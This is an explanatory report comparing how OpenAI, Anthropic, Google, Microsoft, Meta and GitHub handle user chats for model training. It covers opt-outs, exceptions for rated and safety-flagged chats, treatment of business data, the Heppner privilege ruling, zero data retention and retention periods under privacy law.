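Few users can join a panel or a data trust, so their only control over training is usually an opt-out switch in a settings menu. With some chatbots, giving a response a thumbs down makes the conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. With most, opting out doesn't affect earlier chats.

### Six companies compared

King and colleagues provide a baseline from May 2025, using 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they took account of Anthropic's policy change that August. They needed so many documents because companies spread the relevant terms over several pages (OpenAI alone used at least six). They found a clear way to opt out only at Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training.

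The table compares the terms for personal accounts in late 2026, with GitHub Copilot in place of Amazon. Most entries come from the companies' current help pages, including OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. The Meta entries are less current because they rely partly on Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025).

| Product | Default | How to refuse | Does refusal cover past chats? | Teenagers |
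|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | On | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | No, only new conversations | A parent can control the setting on a linked account |
| Claude (Anthropic) | On unless the user switches it off when asked | Turn off model improvement in the privacy settings | The user can keep a past chat out of later training by deleting it | No accounts under 18 |
| Gemini (Google) | On for adults | Turn off "Keep activity" | No, only future chats | Off until the teenager turns it on |
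| Copilot (Microsoft) | On for signed-in adults, except in six countries | Turn off "Model training" | No, only future conversations | No training on signed-in users under 18 |
| Meta AI (Meta) | On | EU: objection form. US: no general opt-out | An EU objection stops later training | Meta excludes the public data of under-18s in the EU, but doesn't mention their chats |
| GitHub Copilot (GitHub) | On for the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans | Turn off "Allow GitHub to use my data for AI model training" | No, collection stops from that point | Student accounts are exempt |

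Among the entries on teenagers, those for Google and Anthropic are older than the rest. Google set out its rule in its August 2025 terms, and King and colleagues reported Anthropic's age limit the same year. GitHub's exemption depends on account type rather than age, and ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* reports that it also covers teachers.

King and colleagues found that Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, but according to its current FAQ, it now trains on uploaded images and files after taking steps to remove identifying details. The opt-out setting is also awkward to find. According to Office Watch's *How to turn off Copilot model training*, Microsoft gives the menu path without explaining which app or website the menu is in.

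People in the EU can use Meta's objection form to refuse training on their public posts and on their interactions with its AI. Briceño (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no way for US users to refuse, and BAA Atlas' *Does Meta AI train on your data?* still listed none in June 2026. A widely shared post had sent Americans to a form that is only for complaints about personal information in the AI's answers.

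Americans can now keep individual conversations out of AI training where Meta offers its new Incognito Chat. MacRumors (2026) reports that Meta neither saves nor logs these conversations, and that it processes them in secure hardware that, according to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta can't access. The mode handles only text, so users can't attach photographs, such as one of a prescription.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also have temporary or incognito modes that keep chats out of training, though OpenAI and Google still store those chats briefly. Such a mode would suit someone who is happy to share most of her chats but wants to keep one about her brother private. However, she has to choose it before the chat starts, and a conversation that begins with back pain can reach a diagnosis three messages later.

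### What the main switch doesn't control

When a ChatGPT user opts out of training, OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations, but it makes no such promise about old ones. Opting out doesn't delete old conversations either, so users have to do that themselves. An objection under the GDPR can also cover data the company already holds, so a European user who wants to protect old chats may need to send an objection as well as opt out.

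Opting in can apply to past data even when opting out does not. Google doesn't train on Gemini audio and live video unless the user turns on a separate setting. Turning it on lets Google use recordings already stored in the user's account as well as future ones, but turning it off later protects only future recordings.

Some products also have several opt-out settings, and a user who changes one could reasonably believe she has opted out everywhere. OpenAI has separate controls for voice and for training on the wider environment in which its coding agent, Codex, works. Changing the main ChatGPT setting doesn't change the one for Codex environments. Google's Gemini settings don't control its other products, and they don't stop Google from processing chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reports that Google decided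 in mid-2026 to train by default on photos and other material that people upload through Search, unless they opt out.

People can also share what others write to them. Meta doesn't train on private messages between friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. In March 2026, it clarified that it may then train on the shared messages. If Ruth's brother messaged her about his lithium and she asked Meta AI to explain the message, her choice could put his words into the training data.

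Google users who opt out of training lose some features. With "Keep activity" off, Gemini can't connect to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Drive, or use a remote browser to carry out tasks, and new chats don't appear in the user's saved activity. OpenAI, by contrast, lets people opt out of training and keep their chat history, and GitHub promises that people who opt out can still use all of Copilot's AI features.

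Google could argue that a feature that works across apps needs stored data, which is a good reason to store the data but not to train a shared model on it. OpenAI's settings show that a company can separate storage from training.

### How Claude and Copilot moved to training by default

Anthropic announced its change on August 28, 2025. Existing users saw a window titled "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies", with a switch labelled "You can help improve Claude". According to *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025), users had to turn off the switch to opt out and had until September 28 to decide. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) now gives October 8 as the deadline. After that date, users had to choose a setting to continue using Claude.

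Anthropic said it wanted to use the chats to make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate, with fewer false alarms, and to improve later models at coding, analysis and reasoning.

Anthropic's earlier terms already let it train its safety team's models on flagged chats, which weakens the safety reason for training on chats by default. Ordinary chats could still help, since a detector also needs examples of harmless conversations, but it would probably need far fewer than training by default provides. The expected improvement in Claude's general abilities better explains the size of the change.

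Users could already opt in under Anthropic's old policy. The update changed the default, though Anthropic presented it as a matter of user choice, as *Anthropic users face a new choice* points out.

The window also combined accepting the new terms, which users had to do to keep using Claude, with agreeing to training, which was optional. Someone who pressed the accept button without noticing the training switch agreed to both. In Europe that wouldn't count as valid consent to training.

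In Anthropic's defence, the window showed the question to every active user. Most people never open a settings menu, so this was better notice than a help page or an email. Anthropic could have kept that advantage and avoided most of the criticism by leaving the switch unset until the user chose on or off.

On March 25, 2026, GitHub announced that it would start training on individual Copilot users' data 30 days later. Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026) reports that GitHub had until then stated that it didn't train on data from any plan. GitHub kept the preferences of users who had already refused to let it collect this data for product improvement. It included users who had left that setting on unless they now objected, although they had made that choice when GitHub wasn't training on their data.

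GitHub's best argument was the gain from training on data from Microsoft's employees. But this also shows that GitHub had a source of data that didn't depend on customers not opting out, and it planned to add data from its own employees. The company could reply that employees of two software companies don't write the full range of code that its customers do.

GitHub also argued that the new default followed established industry practice. heise online's *Only with opt-out* (2026) reports that GitHub cited Microsoft, Anthropic and the programming-tool maker JetBrains as precedents. This is a poor argument for a default, since each company that switches becomes a precedent for the next. Anthropic had made its change only seven months before GitHub cited it.

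Many developers objected. HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* counted 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments on GitHub's discussion thread. Feld (2026), in *Opt Out Is Not Consent*, wrote that he was "appalled" and called the setting buried. *Copilot's April 24 Data Policy* (Vazquez-Elsayed, 2026) criticised the switch's confusing wording and the lack of a direct link to it in GitHub's email to users. ITPro, however, found opting out fairly straightforward. Both assessments can be right, because the setting is easy to change for someone who has the page's address.

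### What Ruth's thumbs down makes available

Whether the company may train on Ruth's chat after she rated it depends on which chatbot she used. If she used ChatGPT, the company may train on the entire conversation under an exception to the opt-out.

Anthropic has a similar exception. After a user gives a rating, it stores the whole conversation and may train on it where the law allows. It first removes the link to the user's ID, and it promises not to combine the feedback with her other conversations, but what she wrote about her brother stays in the text. Anthropic leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied it into the chat.

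Google's exception is the broadest. If a user who has turned off "Keep activity" sends feedback, Google collects their chats from the last 24 hours, along with uploads and data from connected apps in those chats. Suppose Ruth had asked Gemini that morning about a dispute with her landlord. If she then submitted a complaint about the lithium draft, Google could collect that conversation too, and specially trained staff review such material.

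The terms at Microsoft and GitHub are better for users who rate replies. Microsoft says it doesn't train on data from people who have opted out, and it states no exception for ratings. GitHub counts ratings as interaction data, which it doesn't use for training if the user has opted out. Under GitHub's rule, Ruth could complain about a Copilot suggestion without making her code available for training.

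The feedback exception is older than the move to training by default. Under Anthropic's earlier opt-in policy, a user who had never opted in could still make a chat available for training by rating it. Wheeler notes that the 2025 terms kept exceptions for both feedback and safety review.

One argument for the exception is that a rating is a voluntary message to the company. Someone who reports a dangerous error presumably wants the company to fix it, which requires seeing the question and the reply. Without the exception, opted-out users would be unable to report problems.

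This justifies letting staff look at the conversation to investigate the complaint, but not training on it, which the user had refused. Google also doesn't seem to need a full day of chats to understand a complaint about one draft. Google replies that the context can help it understand the feedback, but it could let the user choose which chats to include.

### Chats flagged for safety review

Users can also lose the protection of an opt-out without pressing anything. If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation for safety review, the company may use it to train models even if the user has opted out. Ruth's question about lithium could trigger such a flag.

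Anthropic's documents differ on the scope of this exception. *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* refers to training models for Anthropic's Safeguards team, which enforces its usage policy. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a broader clause from the terms of service, which also allows training to "advance our safety research". That wording could cover experiments on the main chat model.

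OpenAI has a safety exception that depends on the type of session. Its Trusted Access programmes let people do more sensitive work. In one of them, Daybreak, OpenAI may train on what users write in their sessions even if they have opted out. OpenAI says this is to prevent cyber misuse. These users have at least joined a special programme, whereas Ruth would not know that her chat had been flagged.

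Microsoft, like Google, doesn't let users opt out of human review for safety. It considers this review necessary when it suspects a violation of its rules.

The case for some exception of this kind is strong. People who misuse a chatbot would be the first to opt out, and a detector trained only on the chats of willing users would miss their methods. The objection is that safety flags also pick out people in distress, whose chats are among the most private a company holds. A narrow exception would meet most of the need. It would let the company train detectors, but not the chat model, on flagged chats, and would require it to drop any chat that a reviewer found was wrongly flagged.

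### Laws that require opt-in

A company can't rely on an opt-out setting where the law requires permission first. American law requires it for some uses of young children's data, and the GDPR often requires it for health data.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has no general legal basis like legitimate interest, so a company that wants to train on identifiable chats normally needs the user's consent. Sensitive information, which includes health data, requires separate consent, so the company can't combine the request with acceptance of a privacy policy. A window like Anthropic's, which combined new terms with a training switch, would be a poor way to obtain separate consent.

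In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like chat services that required providers to get separate consent before training on users' interaction data. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally, such as companion apps, so it would not have applied to an ordinary coding assistant. Such a rule protects users more if it covers every chat, as the draft did, than if it covers only sensitive information such as health data, because a companion app can learn a great deal about someone from messages that contain none.

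Microsoft doesn't train on Copilot users' data in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. It says it may expand training to more countries gradually so that it complies with local privacy laws. These exclusions aren't evidence that all six countries require opt-in consent. David Evan Harris, who teaches AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Briceño that people in South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have a legal right to opt out, which Americans lack.

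Opt-in laws help people who don't know that training happens, the group an opt-out right helps least. They don't guarantee a well-informed answer, since a company can still describe only the benefits of training. They also reduce the amount of data available, by an amount that depends on how many people would agree.

### How many people refuse

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and GitHub don't give opt-out rates in their help pages and announcements about training. The best substitute is Malki and colleagues' British survey, in which 7.1% of all users had opted out, including about a quarter of those who knew they could. If all users knew and opted out at the latter rate, roughly 75% would still take part. For opt-in, the nearest figure is the 7% in noyb's German poll about social media data.

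A reader poll about GitHub's change suggests why the default matters so much. HackerNoon's *GitHub Wants Your Private Code to Train AI* gives these results:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Every platform does this eventually | 27% |
| Already opted out and considering another service | 20% |
| Opting out but staying on GitHub | 20% |
| Fine with it | 18% |
| Don't care enough to act | 15% |

The respondents were self-selected readers of a technology site, so the 40% who had opted out or planned to is not an estimate for GitHub's users. If only those who were fine with training would have opted in, 18% of respondents would participate under an opt-in policy and 60% under an opt-out policy. The difference is the 42% who were resigned or indifferent and would keep the default setting.

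Google may have better evidence. Under its 2025 terms, Gemini's setting was on by default for adults and off by default for teenagers, so the company could compare how many adults left it on with how many teenagers turned it on. Teenagers and adults differ in other ways, but the comparison would still be more useful than a poll. A company could get clearer evidence by showing new adult users the same question with the switch randomly set to on, off or neither, and it could then publish the results.

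### What refusals cost a developer

Each refusal leaves the developer with less data. Suppose it needs 100,000 positive reactions to train a reward model, as many as there were hearts in Meta's dataset, and 0.1% of messages get one. If p is the share of messages from people who take part, the number of messages the service has to handle is

$$N = \frac{100{,}000}{0.001 \times p}$$

| Share taking part | Messages needed | Time at 10 million messages a day |
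|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 million | 10 days |
| 70% | 143 million | 14 days |
| 5% | 2 billion | 200 days |

The calculation assumes that people who take part react as often as everyone else. The developer loses only four days under an opt-out regime with 70% participation, but waits more than six months under an opt-in regime with 5%, which is a serious problem for a method that needs recent data.

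The feedback exception changes this result for explicit ratings. If a company can train on any conversation that a user rates, it loses no ratings when users opt out, as long as they keep rating conversations. It loses only their implicit feedback. The exception is therefore valuable to developers, and companies with the broadest exceptions have less reason to worry about opt-outs than the table suggests.

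Refusals can also make the data misleading. Suppose 70% of users take part and 60% of them prefer style A, a warm and chatty reply, to a brief one. Among the 30% who refuse, only 20% prefer style A. The log shows 60% support for it, but the true share among all users is

$$0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48$$

A developer who trusted the log would choose the style that most users don't want.

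More data of the same kind would fix the shortage but not this error. The margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points with 100,000 comparisons from people who take part, and about 0.03 with 10 million. Both estimates centre on 60%, so the larger sample only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. The error equals the share of people who refuse multiplied by the difference between the two groups, here 0.3 × 40 = 12 percentage points. It disappears if people who refuse have the same preferences as everyone else.

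An opt-in regime therefore doesn't necessarily produce more biased data than an opt-out regime. If the 5% who opt in resemble the 70% who wouldn't have opted out, 60% of the users in the log still prefer style A. The developer needs 14 times as many messages, but the error stays at 12 points. If the 5% are unusually keen on chatty replies and 80% of them prefer style A, the error grows to 32 points.

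To correct the bias, the developer needs information about the people missing from the log. It could ask a random sample of them which style they prefer, without using their chats. With 1,000 answers, it could estimate the share who prefer each style to within about 2.5 percentage points and give the group its proper weight of 30%. But some people who refuse training will also ignore the survey, and those who answer may not represent the rest.

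## Why business data are excluded and what that costs

Many people are missing from a developer's training logs because they use the product through an employer whose contract excludes their chats from training by default, not because they opted out. Suppose again that Ruth, a nurse, asks about a patient's lithium through her hospital's ChatGPT Enterprise account. OpenAI isn't allowed to train on that chat unless the hospital agrees, and Ruth doesn't have to change any setting.

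### What a processor may do

OpenAI is the hospital's processor, and in its data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025) it agrees to handle customers' personal data only on their documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise, and only to deliver the service. Training a model for other customers isn't part of that service, so it would make OpenAI a controller.

As a controller, OpenAI would need its own legal basis, and legitimate interest would be harder to defend here than for Ruth's private account. The patient may not know that her nurse uses ChatGPT, and she has no setting to change. Her diagnosis is health data, so OpenAI would also need an exception under Article 9. The hospital would have to justify letting a supplier use patient records for the supplier's benefit.

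The GDPR doesn't outright forbid providers from training on business customers' data. A customer with less sensitive data could agree to let the provider train on it as a separate controller, so excluding business data is a commercial choice as well as a consequence of the GDPR's controller and processor roles.

The processor argument also covers only personal data. A chemical company's production method may contain none, but the company still wouldn't want a rival's chatbot trained on it. Contracts therefore go further than data protection law. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic may not train on anything a business customer or its users submit, or on Claude's replies, and must treat all of it as the customer's confidential information.

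### The standard terms and the sharing programmes

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement rules out using customers' content to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. This covers the API, through which other companies' software uses a model. GitHub excludes data from Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise and enterprise-owned repositories, and says these protections still apply when it shares data with Microsoft.

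For developers, Google's rule depended instead on whether they paid. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google acted as a data processor for paid use and didn't use those prompts or replies to improve its products. It could train on prompts and replies from unpaid use, and human reviewers could read them. But in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, the paid terms applied to everyone.

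| Provider | Default for organisations | How an organisation can share data | What it gets in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No training | An owner of the account turns on sharing, for all projects or some | Free use or discounts, for those that qualify |
| Anthropic | No training | The customer joins the Development Partner Program | The terms promise nothing |
| Google (Gemini API, 2024 terms) | No training on paid use | The developer uses the unpaid service, outside Europe | Free use |
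| GitHub | No training on Business and Enterprise plans | GitHub announced no sharing programme | Not applicable |

According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers that switch on "Development Partner Mode" let the company train on the data they submit.

OpenAI offers more in exchange for data. According to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible organisations can get up to 1 million free tokens a day on its larger models and 10 million on its smaller ones, or a quarter of that in the lower usage tiers. Organisations that share their evaluations can run up to seven a week for free. Those that share data from reinforcement fine-tuning, which adapts a model to their own tasks, pay less to use the resulting model.

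These allowances could bring in a lot of data. If a conversation takes 5,000 tokens, 1 million tokens a day cover 200 conversations, and 50 organisations would supply a million conversations in 100 days. But API traffic doesn't automatically include what a person clicked or edited in the customer's own app. OpenAI also tells participants to leave out sensitive, confidential and proprietary information, which removes much of what distinguishes professional work from public text.

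The free tokens may conflict with OpenAI's addendum, in which OpenAI promises not to give customers anything of value in exchange for personal data where American privacy laws apply. OpenAI can answer that participants must have permission to share what they send, but ordinary personal data, such as a name in a support request, needn't be sensitive or confidential. A shop that shared its customers' chats for free tokens might be selling personal data under California's privacy law, in which case the customers could refuse the sale.

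OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms also let them use customer feedback, but neither feedback clause specifies whether a rating includes the rated conversation. The natural reading is that it doesn't, because the conversation remains customer content. OpenAI's Playground, a test page for developers, works this way. The thumbs-down button appears only if the organisation has enabled sharing, and the person who presses it then chooses whether to send the conversation.

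### Why customers insist

In both the US and the EU, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. If a company let its supplier train a model on a secret, a rival could argue that the company hadn't taken those steps. The chance that the model would reproduce the secret may be tiny, but the company gains little from accepting that risk, since one customer's data barely improves a shared model.

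A work account can also record an employee's mistakes, half-finished drafts and questions about parental leave. Her employer can't easily get valid consent to train on these, because she depends on the employer and may not feel free to refuse. OpenAI's addendum makes the business that holds the account responsible for any notices and consents the law requires, and the people concerned can include that business's own customers and suppliers.

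Professional confidentiality is stricter still. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated businesses told the company that rules limit who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A supplier's reviewers lack the clearance that the businesses' own reviewers have. Businesses may also have to notify every client and rewrite contracts if they add a supplier that stores such data.

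### United States v. Heppner

In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan considered how a consumer chatbot's terms affect confidentiality and ruled that prosecutors could read documents recording a defendant's exchanges with Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning that he was the target of a criminal investigation. FBI agents later searched his home and seized the documents, about 31 in all.

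Heppner had claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects communications that meet three conditions:

1. They are between a client and a lawyer.
2. The client intends them to be confidential, and they stay confidential.
3. Their purpose is to obtain or give legal advice.

Rakoff found that Heppner's chats with Claude lacked at least two of the three elements of attorney-client privilege. Claude isn't a lawyer, and he considered that enough to reject the claim. He also held that the chats weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect prompts and replies, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. He considered it a closer question whether Heppner had sought legal advice from Claude, but Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

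Heppner's claim to work product protection, which covers material prepared for litigation, also failed because his lawyers hadn't asked for the documents and the documents didn't reflect their strategy. In a footnote, Rakoff added that Heppner had waived privilege over anything he had learned from his lawyers and then typed into Claude.

The opinion oversimplifies training. It cites the privacy policy of February 2025, when Anthropic trained on a consumer's chats only if the user had opted in or rated a reply, or if a safety system had flagged the chat. Rakoff didn't examine whether any of these applied to Heppner. *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant’s Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool*, a note by the law firm Cahill, points out that he also didn't consider the possibility of opting out of training. Opting out might not have changed the result, though, because Anthropic would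 still have had the right to disclose the chats.

Two writers at Lawfare, a legal affairs site, accept the outcome but object that the judge made a defendant's ability to prepare his defence depend on a company's terms of service. Their criticism is fair, because the ruling that Claude isn't a lawyer already decided the privilege claim, and lawyers routinely store privileged letters with online services that may also have to disclose data.

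A business account would solve only part of the privilege problem. Anthropic's commercial terms make the content confidential and forbid training on it, which addresses much of what Rakoff said about confidentiality, but Claude still isn't a lawyer. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that his reasoning also applies to some enterprise tools that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. Rakoff suggested that Claude might count as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had told the client to use it. A company that wants privilege therefore needs both a good contract and its lawyers directing the work.

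One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists non-public AI tools among the questions the judge left open, and contrasts the case with a Michigan ruling on someone who used ChatGPT while representing themselves in a civil case. Self-representation may explain some of the contrast, because a person without a lawyer does the lawyer's work of preparing the case.

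### Zero data retention

A provider that doesn't train on a customer's data may still store it, so customers with strict duties ask for zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't keep prompts or replies after processing a request. It makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report. Anthropic approves zero data retention case by case. Under these arrangements, it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse.

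Zero retention makes the exclusion from training much harder to reverse, because a provider that later changes its terms still can't train on chats it never stored. The provider also can't review a failed task to find out what went wrong.

In June 2026 Anthropic limited the zero-retention option for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that the company would keep prompts and replies for 30 days, even for customers with zero retention, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works. By default no employee could read the stored chats, but approved reviewers could see those that software had flagged.

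Regulated customers objected, and in September Anthropic announced a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Software looks for signs of misuse and alerts the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. OpenAI had previewed a similar design in August that shows it the type and severity of a problem but doesn't let its staff see the content. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default for the newest models, with temporary zero retention for eligible customers.

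Anthropic says it didn't introduce the 30-day rule to train on business data and has never trained on that data without explicit permission. Its terms support its account of the rule, since they add a right to store and review chats for safety but keep the ban on training. If Ruth's hospital used Claude and a safety system flagged her question about lithium, a reviewer might read it, but Anthropic couldn't train on it. If she asked the same question from her private account, a flag could make it available for training even though she had opted out.

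### What developers can't learn

Excluding business data changes the mix of tasks in a log as well as its size. The table starts with 100 tasks in invented proportions. Two-thirds of the work tasks are assumed to run through business accounts, including nine of the ten long agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps on its own.

| Type of task | All use | Left in the log | Share of the log |
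|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 5 | 5 | 8% |
| Other personal use | 35 | 35 | 58% |
| Short work tasks | 50 | 19 | 32% |
| Long agentic work | 10 | 1 | 2% |

Excluding business data reduces work from 60% of use to about a third of the log, and long agentic work almost disappears. Companionship makes up a larger share of the log, although the amount of it is unchanged. A reward model trained on this log would mostly learn what people like in personal conversations, so it might favor the kind of warm reply that pleases a lonely user but may irritate an accountant at work.

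A developer can give the rare tasks more weight. To restore the original mix, each long agentic task would have to count ten times as much as a personal chat. But if the remaining examples come from hobbyists and freelancers, their habits would also count ten times as much. Weighting also can't add a hospital's internal systems or a bank's approval process to the training data if neither appears in the log.

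The best evidence that work data are valuable is the gain GitHub reported from training on Microsoft employees' data. GitHub had built its first models from public data and hand-written code samples, so the model learned something from professional interactions that it hadn't learned from the earlier data. But GitHub didn't report how this gain compares with the gain from individual customers' data, so the result doesn't show how much it loses by excluding businesses.

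Most hospitals and law firms don't develop general AI models, so training on data from an AI developer's own staff works much better for code than for medicine or law. It also raises the problem of employee consent again, and GitHub's announcement doesn't mention whether Microsoft's employees could refuse.

Providers can still learn something without customers' text. Google's 2024 terms let it use technical data from paid services, such as error reports, token counts and performance measures. These data can show that a feature often fails, but rarely why. Anthropic's terms allow a customer to fine-tune a model on its own data for its own use. The hospital could then get a model that suits its nurses, but no other hospital would benefit.

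Excluding business data has evidently not severely held back model development. Anthropic describes its latest models as a substantial step up in areas including software engineering and agentic work, and it trained them without business data unless customers had agreed. Developers can simulate a coding task and check the result by running the code. The loss is probably greater in work where success depends on a client's reaction or becomes clear only months later.

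### Personal accounts at work

Suppose the hospital has no chatbot, and Ruth pastes a patient's notes into her personal ChatGPT account to draft a discharge letter. OpenAI's consumer terms apply, so OpenAI may train on the conversation unless she has opted out. OpenAI has no contract with the hospital and can't easily tell that the notes belong to a hospital. The patient is in the same position as Ruth's brother, except that the hospital also owes the patient a professional duty.

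GitHub partly solves this problem for code by excluding enterprise-owned repositories from training, which can protect the code even when a programmer uses a personal plan. This depends on the employer keeping the code in such a repository, and a chatbot has no comparable label for pasted text. A provider could scan chats for letterheads and patient numbers, but it would have to inspect everyone's messages more closely.

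Employers therefore make their own rules. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for university code only through university-managed licences. Staff may use a personal plan only if they have switched off training and obtained written approval in advance. Requiring both is sensible, because opting out doesn't make GitHub the university's processor or give the university control over what GitHub stores.

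Such rules are easy to break, and when people do, some of the missing professional work enters the training data. A developer can't treat this as a remedy for the skew, because the employer hasn't agreed to the training and the user may not have had the right to share the material.

### Is privacy a paid feature?

Critics can argue that excluding business data gives businesses privacy by default, while individuals have to find a setting to opt out. Defenders can reply that individuals can still refuse, for free.

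Whether a provider excludes data from training depends mostly on whether the customer is an organisation, which has lawyers and can take its business elsewhere, or an individual, who accepts standard terms. Price is a weaker explanation. GitHub trains by default on data from its paid Copilot Pro and Pro+ plans, and Claude's paid Pro and Max plans come under its consumer terms. Google's old API terms did tie privacy to payment, but in Europe they gave free users the same protection as paying users.

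Defenders can also argue that organisations need more protection because they hold other people's secrets, as hospitals do. But Ruth's private chat contains her brother's diagnosis, and writing it at home doesn't make it less sensitive. If duties to third parties justify excluding business data by default, they also support excluding health chats from personal accounts.

The right to opt out of training gives individuals some of the protection that business customers have, but not all of it. Few individuals use it, and some companies make exceptions for chats that users rate or that are flagged for safety. Opting out also doesn't make a chat the user's confidential information under the contract, which might matter to a judge who reasons as Rakoff did. OpenAI asks an organisation before training on its data and may give it free tokens in return, but it includes an individual subscriber's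 chats unless she objects.

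## Retention limits, deletion and court orders

Users who haven't opted out of training, or who opted out and then rated a reply, can still delete their chats. Deletion keeps the chats out of a model if the company hasn't trained on them yet, but it doesn't change a model already trained on them. Retention periods also determine how many old chats exist when a court demands them as evidence or a bankrupt company puts them up for sale.

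### Storage limitation and the right to erasure

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR, a company may keep personal data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the company must choose and justify one for each purpose, and tell users what it is or how it decides. A company that needs to keep flagged chats for two years to investigate abuse can't use that as a reason to keep chats for training just as long.

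Storage limitation applies even if nobody complains, whereas the right to erasure in Article 17 usually starts with a request. Ruth can demand erasure on several grounds, including these:

- The company no longer needs the chat for the purpose it collected it for.
- The company relied on her consent, and she has withdrawn it.
- She has objected, and the company has no overriding grounds.
- The company used the chat unlawfully.

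The company normally has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. It may refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or if EU or national law requires it to keep them. Ruth's brother has the same right, but he would first have to learn that the chat exists.

A company that has cut the link between a chat and an account may be unable to find the chat. Under Article 11, it doesn't have to collect more data just to identify Ruth, or erase the chat unless she supplies information that identifies it as hers. She could send the company a quote from her draft to the doctor. If the company can search its stored text, it would then struggle to argue that it couldn't find the chat.

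### Current retention periods

The table lists the main retention periods in the companies' recent terms. The sources are Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?* (for the API), and the consumer help pages of Google and OpenAI.

| Type of chat | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| Claude: deleted by the user | Up to 30 days after deletion |
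| Claude: training switched on | Up to 5 years in the training systems, de-identified |
| Claude: rated by the user | 5 years |
| Claude: flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years, and safety scores for up to 7 |
| Anthropic's business API | Up to 30 days after it arrives, with exceptions |
| Gemini: saved in the user's activity | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
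| Gemini: temporary, or "Keep activity" off | 72 hours |
| Gemini: seen by human reviewers | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes her copy |
| ChatGPT: deleted by the user | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions |
| ChatGPT: temporary | Up to 30 days |

The 30-day retention period for ordinary Claude and ChatGPT chats starts when the user deletes a chat, so an undeleted chat can stay in the user's history for years. In 2025, Anthropic extended retention to five years for people who allow training and said everyone else would keep the existing 30-day period. People who refuse training still have to delete their chats themselves, because Anthropic doesn't automatically delete them after a month.

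The companies also differ in how they treat de-identified copies of chats. Anthropic promises not to use a deleted chat in future training, even though the copy in its training systems is de-identified. To keep that promise, it must be able to match the copy to the original chat, which makes the copy pseudonymised rather than anonymous under the GDPR. OpenAI's deletion promise doesn't cover copies that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. Google disconnects chats from accounts before outside reviewers see them, and keeps those copies even if the user deletes the original chat. Cutting the link to the account protects users if someone steals the dataset, but it can also leave them unable to have the copies deleted.

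When she gives a thumbs down, the company keeps the conversation longer and can use it for training. With Gemini's "Keep activity" switched off, Google would normally keep her chat for 72 hours, but if she sends feedback, it may keep the chat for three years. Anthropic keeps a rated Claude conversation for five years, down from ten years in *Data input controls and audit*, an earlier statement of its terms.

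King and colleagues found in 2025 that some developers kept chats indefinitely. A company could defend this for chat history that the user wants to keep. Indefinite retention is much harder to justify under the GDPR for training data, because the company would have to argue that it will always need the chats for training.

### Children's recordings on Alexa

American law also allows an online service to keep data from a child under 13 only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it collected the data.

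In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of breaking this rule with Alexa, its voice assistant. They alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. When parents did ask, Amazon allegedly failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. Amazon denied violating the law but agreed to pay $25 million, and the settlement bars it from training its algorithms on data that users have asked it to delete.

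Amazon had a reason to want children's recordings, since children speak differently from adults and a speech system trained mostly on adults will misunderstand them. That is a reason to have some of the recordings, but not to keep all of them forever. The FTC's 2025 amendments to the children's privacy rule explicitly forbid indefinite retention.

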